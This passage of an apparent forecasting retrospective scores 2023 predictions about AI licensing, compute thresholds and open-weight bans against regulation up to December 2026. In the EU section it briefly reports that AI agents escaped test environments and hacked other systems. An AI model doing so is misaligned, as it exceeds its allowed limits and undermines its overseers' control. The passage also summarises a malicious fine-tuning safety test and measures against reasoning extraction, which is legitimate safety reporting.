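Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern business school came closer to a forecast. He told Axios he worried that companies which praised regulation in general would object to every specific proposal, as they had with social media bills. This is not scored either, because it was a worry rather than a prediction, but it was shrewd. In August 2024, OpenAI publicly opposed California's SB 1047, the first serious American bill on large models. "Every" was too strong, because Anthropic endorsed California's next attempt a year later.

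### What governments did

No American or European rule on large training runs has required a developer to get permission first.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Permission needed before training? | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Training runs above 10^26 FLOP | Report plans, security and test results to the government | No | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
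| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | No | In force; the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, outside audits | No | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
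| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, on similar terms to California after amendment | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
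| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies that signed | Internal safety teams, outside auditors | No | Voluntary; first deadline is 31 December 2026 |

President Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some power over industry. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of safety tests, but they did not have to wait for a reply. The threshold was the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in July, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so the rule targeted models that did not yet exist. Models trained mainly on biological data had a much lower threshold, 10^23. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the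 order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

The European threshold has lasted longer. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning one that could spread across the whole EU market. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model does not pose this risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk and can change the threshold, which partly answers the complaint about efficiency. An open-weight model above the threshold loses the exemptions that apply to smaller open models.

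The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now inspect a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that, according to some lawyers, the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act restricts developers more once a model is on the market than during development, which is nearly the opposite of what a training licence would do.

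California came closest to the regime that critics feared. SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But developers would have judged that risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could have sued later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. His argument was close to the critics' case against compute thresholds.

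Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but lighter duties. A developer must publish its approach to catastrophic risk and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Illinois passed a frontier model bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

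The states adopted many of the conditions in the Hawley–Blumenthal framework, such as risk plans and incident reports, but not its licence requirement. Their laws look much like the disclosure regime that Hawley had described to Axios.

Among the large AI powers, China has the closest thing to a licence. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. In practice, companies wait for approval. The rules do not restrict training, set no compute threshold, and do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public.

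US federal policy moved towards voluntary commitments. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in mid-September he called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Two weeks later he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may suffer politically, but it does not need permission to train a model.

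### The federal bills of 2026

Four proposals for a federal law attracted attention in 2026, and none had become law by 6 December.

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June. It borrowed heavily from California. Roll Call reported that its main duties began at $500 million in annual revenue, and that it defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers who broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate model development for three years. According to a fact sheet from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would require transparency reporting from frontier developers and exempt open-source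 developers and startups.

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to a summary on Capitol Releases. The bill's licences are for the auditors. The sponsors have also moved away from relying on FLOP alone, and a press release from the Office of Jay Obernolte ties coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments".

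Its progress has been slow. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills to clear committee had reached the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that ran past the November elections.

The Senate draft goes further. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States would lose the power to enforce some of their own laws. The negotiators were the majority leader, John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026),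 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that they had not published a text by mid-September.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September, talks on the bill had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

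Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not defer to the department's judgment. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. According to one critic Hashim cites, the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of releasing the model. Outside evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that does AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part about overriding state law.

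The Senate and Anthropic drafts would both let the government stop a model, but neither creates a licence, which would require the developer to convince an official before going ahead. Under the Senate draft, the official has to act first, and the company may then go to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the official has to win in court before the model is affected. If either draft passed, it could count as a correct 2023 forecast of "government power to block dangerous models", but not of licensing.

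The fourth proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would restrict training itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Of the four proposals, it comes closest to the government moratorium called for in the 2023 pause letter. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress.

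Hawley and Blumenthal are also still pursuing AI legislation. In September they pressed for a vote on a bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, Solender reported.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats, who will control the next Congress, argue that the pace of AI development demands action, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). A federal law in 2027 is quite possible, but it would come too late for undated forecasts from 2023, whose deadline was 6 December 2026.

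### The scores

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Jurisdiction and deadline | Probability | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a3orn, 2023 | A licensing law shuts down open models | United States, end of 2025 | None (story) | Cannot be scored | None |
| 1a3orn, 2023 | If heavy regulation passes, the dynamics in more than one story appear | United States, undated | 0.90 | Cannot be scored | None |
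| Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2023 | Licensing would buy a few years at most | Any, undated | 0.95 | Cannot be scored | None |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2023 | The cost of training a model of given ability is likely to keep falling | Worldwide, 6 December 2026 | 0.70 | Happened | 0.09 |
| Howard, July 2023 | Strict licensing will likely be ineffective or counterproductive | Any, undated | 0.70 | Cannot be scored | None |
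| TIME's interviewee, 2023 | The action is in agencies, courts and states | United States, 6 December 2026 | 0.70 | Cannot be scored | None |
| Chollet, November 2023 | Compute caps will not age well | Any, undated | 0.95 | Cannot be scored | None |

Most of the critics' claims were about what a licence or a cap would do, and they remain untested because nobody imposed either on training. A reader who ignored 1a3orn's preface and took the story as a prediction would give it a probability of 0.95 and a score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. That score would be unfair to 1a3orn, who said clearly what the stories were for, but it indicates roughly how badly anyone who believed them literally would have done.

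Europe's AI Act could be called heavy regulation, but it does not meet 1a3orn's condition. The stories are about regulators who approve or refuse a model or a request for computing time, and the Act has no such step. Even if the Act counted, the predictions would be hard to score. They include safety staff wasting effort on the wrong problems and officials favouring companies they already know. Both may be happening in Europe, but there is no agreed way to check.

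Narayanan and Kapoor's score of 0.09 is good, but their forecast was easy, because training costs had been falling for years and hardly anyone in 2023 expected the decline to stop. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, while Altman had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The two figures probably do not cover the same expenses, but that cannot explain the whole gap. Their harder claim was that capable developers would become too numerous to police. By September 2026 this had not happened for the most advanced models in the United States, where Rozen still named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the leading developers.

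Chollet's remark was about caps, and a threshold that requires a company to file a report is not a cap. This makes the remark hard to score, even though compute thresholds exist and some have become outdated. A new president removed the American threshold, but not because it had become obsolete. California supplements its threshold with a revenue test, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors prefer to look at research spending. The European threshold is still in force.

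The forecast by TIME's interviewee described the next three years better than any of the others. Congress passed no law on training or releasing frontier models, but California and New York did, and the executive branch issued rules and later revoked them. The forecast still gets no credit in the table because "action" is too vague to score.

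## Bans on publishing model weights

A rule on training compute affects only the few organisations that can afford a large run, but a ban on publishing weights would affect far more people, including hobbyists who adapt other people's models and the websites that host the files. Neither the European Union, the United States nor China had adopted such a ban by 6 December 2026, though in May 2023 some readers of a draft European law thought it contained one.

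### The Technomancers article

On 11 May 2023, two committees of the European Parliament approved an amended draft of the EU's AI Act. By 13 May, people were sharing an article about it from the website Technomancers, *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023). On 19 May, someone posted the link on a mailing list of RIPE (2023), a forum for the people who run Europe's internet networks.

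The author claimed that the Act would ban American companies such as OpenAI, Amazon and Google from offering API access to generative models, which lets other people's programs send requests to models on the companies' servers. Every model would need a licence before anyone could offer it in Europe, and licensing would be long and costly. A company that offered an unlicensed model would pay €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. Open-source developers would be liable for releasing unlicensed models, and GitHub for hosting them.

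The most technical claim concerned LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that lets volunteers adapt large models on modest hardware. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number. LoRA leaves each large table unchanged and trains two narrow ones, whose product it adds to the original. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two tables of 4,096 by 8 hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Under the heading "LoRA Essentially Banned", *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* argued that even if a volunteer project could somehow get certified, it would need a new certificate each time it used LoRA to expand the model.

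The article mostly describes a draft law, but the author added, "I suspect this law will pass", so each claim about the draft was also a prediction about future European law. The conversion table has no entry for "I suspect", and the closest is "I expect", at 0.70.

### What Parliament had approved

The draft did exempt some open-source AI. Paul Keller examined the exemption on the day of the vote in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023), for the European think tank Open Future, and found that it covered very little. The exemption excluded high-risk and prohibited systems, any system that talks to people directly or generates deepfakes, and "foundation models", which the draft defined as models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many different tasks. Any large language model would fit that definition.

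A new Article 28b would have required developers of foundation models, even those who gave their models away, to assess and reduce risks, examine their training data for bias, save energy where they could, write extensive documentation and register the model in an EU database. Keller thought these requirements would be "very difficult to meet for all but the largest players". He counted six uses of the word "appropriate" in Article 28b, a word that left developers to guess how much work would be enough.

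He also found that the draft contradicted itself. Under one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, posting open-source components on an open repository did not count as placing them on the market, but Article 28b covered open-source foundation models. A volunteer who uploaded one could not tell which passage would prevail. The law firm Fieldfisher thought the draft was severe even for large companies, and that if it were already in force, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market immediately.

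Technomancers had therefore identified a real problem, but several of its claims were wrong even about the draft. Software Crisis, a European software blog whose author admitted to not being a lawyer, reviewed the claims within days.

As for GitHub, the blog pointed to Article 2(5), which left the EU's existing liability rules for online hosts untouched. Those rules also forbid governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. A later clause of the same article ended with "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models", and the blogger guessed that American readers had applied that sentence to every earlier clause. On that reading, the EU would also have given up its power to protect consumers and workers from foundation models, which EU lawmakers cannot have intended.

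On certificates, the blog noted that the draft kept "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect people's health or liberty, separate from foundation models. Technomancers had apparently applied the duties for high-risk systems to foundation models. Fine-tuning would require developers to register a model again only if it made a substantial change that they had not planned for, and many fine-tuned models would be too specialised to count as foundation models. The original developer would carry most of the duties, so people who built on a compliant model, by fine-tuning it or through an API, would "probably be fine".

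The blog was less convincing about the burden of compliance. It said the duties, apart from registration, were things developers should be doing anyway. That may be true of a company that sells software to banks, but it doesn't address Keller's worry about volunteers. The blogger also reported that most people expected few major changes to the draft. That expectation turned out to be badly wrong.

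GitHub did not act as though it expected to be outlawed. Its chief legal officer praised Parliament's provisions for open source and asked for more clarity about foundation models in *The EU A.I. Act can get democratic control of artificial intelligence* (McKinley, 2023). GitHub also joined other open-source organisations in a letter to legislators and worked with them on a policy paper, according to its *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023).

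### The Act that passed

Parliament, the member states and the Commission agreed on a final text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The negotiators had rewritten the section on foundation models, renaming them general-purpose AI models and splitting them into two levels. Keller had proposed a similar split in May, but he wanted the heavier duties to depend on how widely a developer deploys a model, while the Act ties them mainly to training compute.

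The first level has a low threshold. Under the European Commission's guidance, summarised in its *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. That amount of compute is typical for a model with about a billion parameters. The second level, "systemic risk", has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

An open-source licence lifts some of the duties on the first level and none on the second.

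| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
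| Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, protect against theft | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains the last column. An open licence makes a model more transparent, so the transparency duties can be lighter, but transparency alone does not make a dangerous model safe.

The exemption has other limits. The weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model must all be public. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Meta's Llama licences probably fail this condition because they require the largest companies to ask for permission. A developer who charges for the model also loses the exemption, according to Osborne (2025) in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, written for the Linux Foundation. Posting the model on an open repository does not count as charging.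 A separate exemption covers complete AI systems rather than models, but Osborne called it narrow. It does not apply to systems that are high-risk or prohibited, or that talk to people or generate content.

The claims in the Technomancers article can now be compared with the law.

- API access: Offering a model through an API counts as placing it on the European market, which brings the duties in the table. It does not require a licence, and OpenAI and Google sell API access in Europe.
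- GitHub: The enacted Article 2(5) still leaves the liability rules for hosts alone, and now refers to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law a host is not liable for illegal material that it doesn't know about, although it has to act once it learns of it.
- LoRA: Somebody who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Even then, they only have to document their own changes and the data they added.
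- Open-source developers: They need no licence, but the Act applies to developers outside Europe who make a model available there, and the Commission can fine them.
- Fines: The maximum for developers of general-purpose models, 3% of turnover or €15 million, is a little below the figure in the article.

The one-third rule is very far from a ban on LoRA. Falcon was trained on about a trillion tokens. Fine-tuning needs at most about as much compute per token as the original training, so a volunteer who adapts Falcon with ten million tokens uses at most about 1/100,000 of its training compute. Reaching one-third would take more than 300 billion tokens. The rule comes from Commission guidelines, which do not bind the courts, so the Court of Justice could set a different threshold, but it would have to be thousands of times lower to affect ordinary hobbyists.

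The article's concern about sanctions against foreign volunteers looks even weaker in practice. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that the EU can hardly enforce its open-source rules, because developers declare their own compliance, regulators cannot verify it, and developers abroad face no serious consequences for ignoring the rules.

Europeans lost access to some open models, though not through a ban. Technomancers had asked what would happen if companies found Europe too difficult and withdrew. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mostly about whether privacy law allowed Meta to train on Europeans' posts. Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 vision models, published that September, granted no rights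 to people or companies based in the EU.

### Sutskever and Jeffries

Companies can also choose to withhold weights. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, spoke to The Verge the day after the company announced GPT-4 without disclosing its size, its training data or how it was built. He said OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research in the past, and that he fully expected it to be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise" within a few years (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). Fortune (2023) repeated the second quotation two days later.

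Sutskever also told Vincent that competition was a more important reason for secrecy than safety at the time, but that this would change as models became capable of great harm. He agreed that outsiders who studied open models would learn things that helped make them safe. In the same article, Jess Whittlestone of a British think tank argued that individual companies should not make these decisions about secrecy, and that independent third parties should help judge whether a model should be released. Her argument was a proposal rather than a prediction, so it gets no score.

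"Fully expect" is stronger than "expect", so the forecast counts as 0.90, the same as 1a3orn's "strongly expect". Taken literally, it was almost impossible to satisfy, because one informed person who disagreed would refute it. A looser reading, in which most governments and experts agree that publishing strong models is unwise, also fails. By 2025 the American government was encouraging developers to publish weights, and OpenAI, which Sutskever had left by then, had published some itself. His view has held up for the best models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still don't publish the weights of theirs.

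Daniel Jeffries made the opposite forecast in his list for 2024. He wrote that open-source AI would take over unless effective altruists and "doomers" (people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe) managed to "regulate open source AI out of existence". He added in brackets that they "almost certainly won't, thankfully". The table gives "almost certainly" 0.95, so his probability for the event was 0.05. That didn't happen, so he scores 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. However, he would have got the same score if a law had banned only the largest open models, which would have been a serious defeat for him.

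The same list contains a more specific prediction that was wrong. Jeffries disliked President Biden's 2023 executive order and its reporting rule for large training runs, and wrote that executive orders often die in court and "that is exactly what will happen here". No court struck the order down, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. If Jeffries had predicted only that the order would not last, he might have earned credit for a prediction that was three weeks early.

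Jeffries also predicted that the EU would scale back the AI Act to avoid strangling potential leading AI companies such as France's Mistral. He noted that member states were already backing away from regulating the training and distribution of models. The forecast cannot be scored because he did not say what counts as scaling back, and the result depends on the starting point. The final Act was much easier on open models than the text Parliament approved in 2023, but negotiators had settled that in December, before the year he was forecasting. The next change came only in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to simplify its implementation.

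### The United States decides to encourage open weights

Biden's executive order directed the Commerce Department to study the risks of models whose weights are widely available and to recommend what to do about them, which worried supporters of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) did the work and reported in July 2024.

The NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for now. It judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, check it against agreed warning signs and act if the danger grew, possibly by restricting access to some models. The advice left developers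 free to publish, but it disappointed people who wanted a firm promise that weights would stay legal.

California's legislature reached a similar position. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would originally have been hard on anyone who published a large model, because it required developers to be able to shut their models down. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that limited this duty to copies under the developer's own control. Under another amendment, anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model would not count as its developer. The original developer remained responsible in that case, which still made companies like Meta nervous about publishing. SB 53, which replaced the bill a year later, has no shutdown duty. Developers still decide whether to release a model, but according to Brookings they must explain how they protect the weights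 of unreleased models and publish a transparency report before releasing or modifying a frontier model.

The federal government became more enthusiastic about open-weight models under Trump. Even Biden's last export rule on model weights, issued in January 2025, had exempted weights that were already public, and the new administration withdrew the rule in May before companies had to comply. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which included a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The plan argued that American open models could become global standards in business and research, and left the choice between open and closed to the developer. Its concern about open models was that other countries might supply them, and it asked officials to evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

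Thirteen days later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with published weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman had said in January that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, as a criminal might, and concluded that it stayed below the level the company considers highly dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a similar test in 2023, though no law required OpenAI to run one.

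### The argument over Chinese models

By 2026 the open models that worried Congress were Chinese. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, said Chinese laboratories had become the global default for open weights. The institute wanted a "safe harbour", or legal protection, for American developers who publish their weights. In 2023 people had argued about whether open models should exist at all, but by 2026 the institute and many in Congress wanted more American ones.

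Senator Hawley made an early attempt at a ban in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, with a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics pointed out that it might make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. The bill did not advance.

In the late summer of 2026, people began to expect the executive branch to act over distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to many questions. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. American companies accused Chinese developers of distilling their closed models on a large scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) recounts talk that the government would put the Chinese companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American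 technology. By mid-October the government had not done so.

Putting the Chinese developers on the Entity List would not in itself have banned their models, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. American cloud providers and chip companies would have had to stop supplying the developers. Many firms would probably have stopped using the models out of caution, though existing copies would have kept working.

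Anthropic had more reason than most to complain about distillation, and in October it described its countermeasures. It stopped users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. It also deployed a detection system, which it says wrongly flags fewer than one request in a thousand, and cut off or charged suspected accounts. Anthropic reported that the measures reduced the amount of extractable reasoning by 90–99% and led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. It acknowledged that they cost money and could disrupt honest customers. It asked other American companies to do the same, because otherwise the copying would move to the least protected model.

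Zhou reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, thought such defences could reduce the need for immediate government action on open models. This would suit both sides, since Anthropic could protect its models without a ban on anyone else's. Critics have long suspected Anthropic's motives. In June 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of believing AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei angrily denied. Amodei has also called the dispute over open source a red herring, and said that when a competitor releases a model he asks only whether it is good.

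Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open-weight models. Zhou explains that it sells more chips when more companies run their own models, whoever made them. During the summer's debate, Nvidia organised an industry letter about open-weight models, which some companies signed late and others never signed. It has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup, and was reportedly discussing a closer relationship. Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each query.

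Congress has concentrated on the government's own purchases. On 1 October Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would forbid federal agencies to buy or use AI models from "foreign entities of concern". The ban would also cover other companies' software built on those models, so an American firm that fine-tuned a Chinese model could lose its government customers. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Department of Defense, and lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Tencent and several others. It would also cover "derivative" models made by fine-tuning, distilling, compressing or merging a banned one. Neither measure had become law by mid-October.

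The rule on derivatives shows how hard it is to control published weights. A contractor may download a model under an American name without knowing that it began as a Chinese one, and a distilled model contains none of the original weights. Officials would have to rely largely on what developers disclose.

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, they found that startups and large companies were adopting the models because these were cheap, good and easy to customise. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool, and warned that removing the models later could take years. The chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models, but they did not recommend banning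 private companies from downloading Chinese ones.

China has also sent mixed signals about open weights. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for spreading AI through the economy that supported open-source communities. A month later a revised official framework for AI safety warned that flaws in open models spread to everything built on them, and that criminals could adapt the models for their own ends. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it withheld those of Qwen3-Max, then its largest. Chinese chatbots need approval before they are offered to the public, but this requirement applies to services and does not forbid developers from posting models online.

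### The SAFE AI Act and permission to publish

A bill introduced late in 2026 would come closer to what Technomancers warned of, though people could easily mistake which one. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, and in early December they released a discussion draft. They promised safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks on frontier developers and civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

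The government would also get "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. A developer could publish weights without asking, unless officials had intervened in that particular case. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) gives a description that fits this. It reports that the SAFE AI Act, the revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, with power to block dangerous models. Of the three, it describes MONITOR as a full licensing regime, in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. According to the article, MONITOR would in effect formalise the way the Trump administration already works, although the reviews the administration set up in June are officially voluntary.

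The SAFE AI Act would therefore not generally require permission to publish weights, although the claim that it would has some merit for the strongest open models. An emergency order can make a company switch off a closed model, but to be effective against an open one it would have to come before publication. Maloy wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which for an open model can begin within hours of publication. A developer planning to publish a frontier model might well wait until officials had seen the test results, even if the law did not require it.

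MONITOR would bar the release of an advanced open-weight model until the regulator approved it. That would make the bill the nearest American equivalent of the licence that Howard attacked in 2023. None of the three bills would override stricter state laws, and none had passed by 6 December.

### The scores

| Forecaster and date | Claim | Jurisdiction and deadline | Probability | Verdict | Brier score |
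|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technomancers article, May 2023 | The AI Act passes | EU, 6 December 2026 | 0.70 | Happened | 0.09 |
| Technomancers article, May 2023 | American companies may not offer API access to generative models | EU, 6 December 2026 | 0.70 | Did not happen | 0.49 |
| Technomancers article, May 2023 | GitHub is liable for hosting unlicensed models | EU, 6 December 2026 | 0.70 | Did not happen | 0.49 |
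| Technomancers article, May 2023 | LoRA is essentially banned | EU, 6 December 2026 | 0.70 | Did not happen | 0.49 |
| Technomancers article, May 2023 | Open-source developers are liable for releasing unlicensed models | EU, 6 December 2026 | 0.70 | Partly happened | 0.49 |
| Technomancers article, May 2023 | Fines reach €20 million or 4% of revenue, whichever is higher | EU, 6 December 2026 | 0.70 | Partly happened | 0.49 |
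| Software Crisis, May 2023 | People who fine-tune a compliant model, or use it through an API, will probably be fine | EU, 6 December 2026 | 0.70 | Happened | 0.09 |
| Fieldfisher, 2023 | If the May 2023 draft were in force, GPT-3 and PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market | EU, undated | 0.70 | Cannot be scored | None |
| Sutskever, March 2023 | It becomes obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is unwise | Worldwide, 6 December 2026 | 0.90 | Did not happen | 0.81 |
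| Jeffries, list for 2024 | Opponents regulate open-source AI out of existence | Any, 6 December 2026 | 0.05 | Did not happen | 0.0025 |
| Jeffries, list for 2024 | Courts strike down Biden's executive order | United States, end of 2024 | 0.95 | Did not happen | 0.90 |
| Jeffries, list for 2024 | The EU scales back the AI Act | EU, end of 2024 | 0.95 | Cannot be scored | None |

The Technomancers article averages 0.42 over its six claims, much worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip. Its only good score is for predicting that the AI Act would pass, which was the easiest of the six predictions in May 2023. The table's scores for the other five are lenient, because the article states flatly what the law would do and hedges only about whether it would pass. If those five claims were each assigned a probability of 0.95, each would score 0.90.

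The formula counts the two claims marked "partly happened" as failures, though they differ from the failures above them because American developers who publish large open models do have duties under European law and can face heavy fines. The article was correct if read as a vague warning that Europe would regulate open models from abroad, but a reader who took it literally and stopped sharing LoRA adaptations would have given up a hobby unnecessarily.

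Jeffries has both the best and the worst score in the table. He correctly predicted that a sweeping change would not happen, but he was wrong about exactly how an order would end. Sutskever's forecast was about opinion, which moved against him in Washington when open models became an area of competition with China. Neither Sutskever nor Technomancers anticipated that the strongest push to restrict open weights in 2026 would come from politicians who wanted more American-made open models.

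## Exclusion from app stores, hosting and cloud services

A government needs a law to stop people from using open-weight models, but a few large companies could make the models very hard to get by changing their terms of service. Most people depend on a handful of companies for the apps they need to run models on a phone, the rented servers they need for models too big for a phone or laptop, and the storage and distribution of model files.

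App stores have the fewest alternatives. A slim majority of American smartphone users have iPhones, which can only install apps from Apple's App Store, and nearly everyone else gets apps from Google Play by default, according to the civil liberties group ACLU of Maine. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents servers to a large share of the internet. Cloudflare protects websites from attackers who try to knock them offline with junk traffic, so a widely disliked site may not stay online without it.

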